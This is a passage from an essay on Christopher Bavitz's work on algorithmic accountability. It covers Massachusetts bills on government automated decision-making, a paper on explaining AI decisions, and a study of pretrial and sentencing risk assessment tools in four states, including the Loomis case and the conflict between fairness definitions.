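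In one of those quotations, Bavitz called the proposals an "important" and "necessary" step toward protecting due process. The bill listed trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements among the subjects the commission should study, and in another quotation Bavitz warned that they "may impact (or impede) the Commission in carrying out its mandate" as well. A commission can hardly assess how an agency tests its software if the agency has promised the vendor not to discuss it. Other supporters raised the same concern, and one group cited Eric Loomis, a defendant who could not learn how a company had calculated the score used in his sentencing.

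The warning was apt because the House bill gave the commission no express power to demand documents from vendors. The commission could have studied secrecy and recommended changes, but it would have needed cooperation, or some other law, to see the information being kept secret.

### What became of the bills

The joint committee approved H.2701 on December 2, 2019, and merged the Senate bill into it. Open States (2019), a website that tracks state bills, lists no action after May 11, 2020, when the bill was referred to House Ways and Means, the committee that reviews spending.

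Sean Garballey, the representative who had presented the bill, tried again in the next two sessions. A new draft reached House Ways and Means in April 2022 and stayed there until the session ended, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making by government* (2022). Another reached the same committee in September 2023, and the Legislature recorded no further action on it by the end of 2024. This last attempt kept the instruction to examine trade secrets (Massachusetts Legislature, 2023). In all, the bill won approval from a policy committee three times but never reached final passage, and the official histories give no reason.

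Massachusetts still had "very few legal limitations" on AI in October 2025, according to Senator Mike Moore's press release *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025). Some of the five bills the committee advanced would set broad rules for developers and users of AI, while others would address specific harms such as election misinformation.

The state's own use of AI was growing in the meantime. In February 2026, Governor Maura Healey announced an assistant that lets state employees use ChatGPT, according to Blank's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the Pioneer Institute, a Boston think tank. The institute's *Massachusetts Has Taken an Important Step on Government AI* counted only 20 AI uses reported by the state, three of which directly served the public. That list is a start on the survey Bavitz had supported,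 but H.2701 would also have counted ordinary statistical scoring, which a list of AI uses could easily omit.

The most ambitious proposal of 2026 covered the models that AI companies build rather than the software that state agencies use to make decisions about residents. In July, the state Senate voted to require independent reviews of leading AI labs' most advanced models at least every 120 days. Reviewers would look for catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures 50 people. The House and the governor had yet to agree as of August 20, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

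## Two co-authored studies: explaining AI decisions and buying risk assessment tools

In the same period as the letters to the Massachusetts legislature about that state's bills, Bavitz co-wrote two longer studies for a wider readership. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when the law should require an explanation of an AI system's decision, and whether the technology could supply one. Bavitz is fourth of ten authors, so the paper is only a rough guide to his own views.

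### Explaining a decision without revealing the code

In this paper, an explanation is an account of how certain factors led to a particular decision, in terms a person can understand. It might identify the factors that mattered most, show whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or show why two similar cases came out differently. Someone who was denied a loan can use the information that low income was the reason, but a record of every calculation inside the bank's software would not help them. A human loan officer can likewise explain a decision without describing their brain activity.

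This is why the group thought a company could explain a decision without revealing its code. A tester can change only one item in the loan application and run it again. If the system refuses a black applicant and approves an otherwise identical white one, race affected the decision, and the law requires no further detail. The tester never sees the formula, so protecting a trade secret is a poor reason to refuse any explanation. The company does have to save the inputs in advance, because it can't rerun a decision without them.

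Doshi-Velez and colleagues started from ordinary social practice to consider when the law should demand an explanation. People expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when finding an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. The law follows this only roughly. For example, a judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness.

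The group proposed holding AI to the same standard as people for now, which means a system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. A lower standard would let institutions escape scrutiny by handing decisions to software, while a higher one could be wasteful, because explanations cost money to build and can push designers toward simpler, less accurate systems. The group's example of a needless explanation was a toaster having to explain why the bread is ready.

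The method works less well for risk assessment tools, which generally leave out race. A tester can't change a missing input, but prior convictions can still act as a proxy for race. The group anticipated this problem and recommended that designers collect data on race and other protected traits, solely to check whether a system uses proxies for them. It also accepted that some discrimination shows up only in statistics about many decisions. A tool could therefore come with an accurate explanation for every defendant and still treat one race much more harshly.

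### What happened in four states

Bavitz's second study, *Assessing the Assessments* (Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues, 2018), was for officials who have to choose a risk assessment tool. Legislators usually decide that courts should have one, but the purchase often falls to generalists who also buy ordinary supplies. The study looked for lessons in four states that had started early. Bavitz is listed first among its five authors, who wrote on their own behalf, not the Berkman Klein Center's.

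In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required courts to use a risk assessment tool to identify defendants who posed a low risk of flight or danger, and to release them. Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, later found that black and white defendants within each county benefited about equally. Across the state, white defendants gained more, because judges in counties with a high proportion of white defendants relaxed their bail practices more than judges elsewhere. The racial gap in pretrial release therefore widened, though on this account the scores were not the cause. Bavitz and colleagues concluded that a state can't predict a tool's effects unless it tells judges how to use it.

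Kentucky has since taken some of these decisions away from judges. Since January 2017, pretrial staff have had to release, without calling a judge, many low- and moderate-risk people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanors. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes the rule as still in force, and according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*, it now covers certain low-level felonies too. The same criteria apply in all 120 counties, so the rule ought to narrow the gap between counties for minor charges, but not for serious ones, which judges still decide.

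Wisconsin made the mistake of starting to use risk assessment tools without rules for them. In 2006, judges and court officials began a pilot in eight counties, hoping to identify low-risk offenders who could receive lighter sentences. Each county chose its own tool. La Crosse County chose COMPAS, which its developer had intended to help corrections agencies manage cases, not to help judges sentence offenders. The legislature did not act until 2009, and it addressed only services for people after conviction.

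A La Crosse court later used a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison over a drive-by shooting. Loomis argued that the score violated due process because it relied on group characteristics, including gender, and neither he nor the court could inspect the formula. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, because the score had not been the only basis for the sentence. It did set limits. Courts may consider COMPAS scores on treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, but may not use them to set a prison term. Any report that contains a score must also warn the judge that:

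- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores describe groups, not individuals;
- some studies have raised concerns about racial bias;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place. The warnings are accurate, but they seem a weak safeguard because they give a judge several reasons to doubt a score without showing how far to discount it. Bavitz and his colleagues complained that courts had used these tools for ten years before anyone set formal limits, but they took no side on the merits of the ruling.

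In 2017, California's 58 counties used nearly a dozen risk assessment tools between them, with no common policy. Human Rights Watch had found that judges in Santa Cruz County followed 84 percent of a tool's recommendations to detain people but only 47 percent of its recommendations to release them. If judges follow a tool mainly when it recommends detention, using it could easily put more people in jail, however well it predicts. A working group of the state's judiciary recommended replacing money bail with a validated, transparent tool free of "implicit or explicit bias". Bavitz and his colleagues liked the demand for transparency but pointed out that the group had not said how to measure bias.

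The study describes Senate Bill 10, which would have put that plan into law, as a recent proposal. California had already enacted it by the time the study appeared, becoming the first state to abolish cash bail, according to Criminal Legal News. Several advocacy groups then argued in Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the draft court rules needed substantial changes to have the best chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. Voters rejected the law in a referendum in November 2020, before it took effect.

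Pennsylvania built its own sentencing tool under a 2010 law. Its sentencing commission held public hearings, studied the tool's racial impact and replaced arrest data with conviction data, which it expected to be less skewed. Although the commission had done much of what reformers usually ask for, opponents forced it to postpone a vote planned for June 2018. They objected that the tool counted only fixed facts, so a juvenile conviction would count against someone for life and rehabilitation would never lower the score. A group of African-American lawyers in Philadelphia said that relying on data from racial profiling "bakes the discrimination in the cake".

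Bavitz and colleagues attributed part of the trouble to poor communication. Few people had come to the early hearings, and some community groups never learned that the commission had dropped arrest data. That explains some of the confusion, but better publicity would not have answered the objection to fixed factors, which was about justice. In 2019 the commission adopted a revised tool that identifies cases where judges may want more information before sentencing.

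### Four questions for buyers

The study drew four questions from these cases that an official should ask before buying. It discussed borrowing from existing checklists, such as the human rights assessments mining companies carry out before they dig. But those mostly test for minimum standards, so they don't help an official choose between two tools that both pass.

Accuracy is the first thing to check when buying a risk assessment tool. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Widely used tools get between 0.65 and 0.75, so they rank roughly one pair in three or four in the wrong order. Accuracy can also vary from place to place. A 2007 report for California's prison system concluded that COMPAS did not predict well there. Bavitz and colleagues therefore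 wanted officials to seek independent validation rather than rely on the seller's claims, and wanted judges and defendants to know the results.

The study repeats the November 2017 letter's advice that policymakers should choose the definition of fairness themselves. It leaves to public debate whether a tool exactly as biased as the judges were would be an improvement if fewer people of every race ended up in jail.

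Bavitz and colleagues used "interpretability" to mean that everyone in the courtroom should be able to tell what a score means and where it came from. A defendant may need to correct a wrong police record, challenge the tool itself, or show that it has misjudged their case, perhaps because they have recovered from the drug problem that raised their score. A judge needs to know which risk the tool predicts and over what period. A five-year forecast of reoffending has limited use at a bail hearing, where the judge may care only about the months before trial. This extends the point Bavitz had made alone about the *Brangan* ruling.

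The last question is operability, or whether staff can use the tool reliably. Some tools involve hundreds of questions, and a small difference in wording, such as "Are you using drugs at the moment?" instead of "Do you use drugs?", may change the answer. Staff may also have to collect records from several agencies and may end up scoring people without all the facts.

These are good questions, but a tool that does well on one may do worse on another. A tool that draws on many changing facts about a person may predict better than a short checklist but be much harder to run. The study notes this trade-off and leaves the buyer to weigh it. It sets few thresholds, though one is that a tool should predict at least as well as the alternatives that don't use an algorithm.

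All four questions depend on transparency, which the study calls necessary but not sufficient. It recommends that states use their buying power to make developers more transparent, whereas Wisconsin had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The case studies provide good evidence that transparency is not sufficient. Publishing Kentucky's formula would not have made judges in different counties use it the same way, and Pennsylvania's relatively open process did not produce a tool that people accepted.

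Whether publishing the algorithm is necessary is more debatable. Bavitz and colleagues wrote that nobody can check a tool's variables for bias unless the algorithm is public. Yet the best-known test of COMPAS came from ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, which compared defendants' scores with their later records while the formula was still secret. Using the method in the 2017 paper, the company could also have addressed part of Loomis's complaint by rerunning his score with only his gender changed. Outsiders probably need data on scores and outcomes most. The formula helps them find out why a tool fails and lets defendants spot errors in their own scoring.

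### Why two definitions of fairness conflict

ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which used data from Florida, found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled 42 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 22 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. These percentages are false positive rates. Other scholars disputed the analysis, and ProPublica itself acknowledged that a given COMPAS score was about equally reliable for both races.

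An invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows how both findings can be true at once. In each group, 60 percent of the defendants the tool labels high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those it labels low risk. A judge can therefore read each label the same way for both groups. The groups differ only in how many people the tool labels high risk, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B.

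| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, reoffended | 300 | 120 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 100 | 160 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |

Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to be labelled high risk. The opposite mistake is more common in group B, where the tool labelled 160 of the 280 people who reoffended (57 percent) as low risk, compared with 25 percent in group A. ProPublica found the same pattern in Florida, where white reoffenders were more often mislabelled as low risk.

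The false positive rates differ because the groups reoffend at different rates, 40 percent in A and 28 percent in B. The state could lower group A's false positive rate to 11 percent, the same as group B's, by moving 333 of group A's 500 high-risk people, chosen at random, to low risk. But 300 of the 833 people then labeled low risk in group A, or 36 percent, would reoffend, compared with 20 percent in group B, so the label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. A better tool would reduce the problem, but as long as the groups' reoffending rates differ, only a perfect one could remove it.

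The arithmetic strongly supports the study's advice that buyers should settle on a definition of fairness early, but it doesn't show which definition to choose. It also relies on the count of reoffending being accurate. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for some of the difference between 40 and 28 percent.

### The case for abandoning the tools

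Bavitz and colleagues said they did not "endorse or reject" risk assessment tools on philosophical grounds. Human Rights Watch had already called on reformers in July 2017 to give them up, saying it might be impossible to remove the racial bias. Human Rights Watch (2020) later told California's Judicial Council that it opposed any use of the tools before trial, even to replace money bail.

A group of 27 researchers made the fullest technical argument against the tools in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). Four of them, including Barabas and Zittrain, had signed the 2017 letter by Barabas and colleagues with Bavitz. In that letter they allowed that the tools might have a place, but now they recommended "turning to other reforms". The copy sent to a court commission in Illinois lists 18 signers, not including Bavitz. The Berkman Klein Center counted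 27, so that copy doesn't settle whether he signed.

The researchers argued in part that violence before trial is too rare to predict. They used figures from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Kentucky now uses. Of every 100 people it flagged for violence, 92 were not arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 98 of every 100 it did not flag. Sarah Desmarais, Brandon Garrett and Cynthia Rudin answered this kind of argument in a Law360 article, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. They said that the tools estimate relative risk and should be judged on how well they rank people.

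Each side has a point. Flagged people were four times as likely as others to be arrested for violence, 8 percent against 2, so the flag does carry information. But a flag that ranks people correctly by risk can still be a bad reason to jail someone. A judge who jailed everyone with a flag would lock up more than eleven people who would not have been arrested for violence for each one who would.

The researchers' other main argument was that arrest records measure policing as well as crime. They cited evidence that African-Americans were 83 percent more likely than whites to be arrested for marijuana offenses at age 22, and 235 percent more likely at 27, though both groups used the drug at similar rates. They concluded that the problem has no technical fix.

 

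The argument is strongest for predictions of new arrests. It is weaker for predictions of missed court dates, because data on those come from court records, although these predictions usually use a defendant's criminal history too. Judges without a tool also see the arrest record, so dropping the score doesn't remove the distortion from the courtroom.

Opponents therefore need an alternative to both the tools and the existing system. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* proposes ending secured money bail, releasing most people, and detaining someone only after a full hearing. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* takes a middle position, listing ten largely unmet requirements that states should address before using the tools further. The four questions in Bavitz's study are closest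 to this middle position, but they suit a state that has already decided to buy a tool. An official could answer all four without asking whether a simple rule, such as releasing everyone charged with a minor offence, would work better.

### How judges respond to scores

Newer research on Kentucky tests the study's advice about guiding judges. Kentucky had used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so the 2011 law did not introduce scoring. In the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, a score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

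In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score by comparing cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes this to the way a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the decision followed the official advice.

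This supports the study's argument that a state must decide what judges should do with a score, and suggests that the wording of the recommendation may matter as much as the formula. It gives less support to the idea in the study that training could help, because a judge who fears blame for releasing a defendant may understand the statistics and still set high bail.

Guidance does not guarantee equal treatment either. In slides on the same research, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Differences between counties, like those Stevenson found, could explain part of that gap.

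The effect on jail numbers is less clear. The Intercept (2020) cited a 13-percentage-point rise in the rate of release without bail in the months after Kentucky made the tools mandatory. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The two findings are compatible, because some people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone free.

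A 2026 bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed to require a validated tool and to limit money bail for eligible defendants. The draft calls for assessing whether a defendant presents a low, moderate or high risk of missing court "or committing a criminal offense". If officials read that as a single rating, judges would again get a score that doesn't show which risk it reflects.
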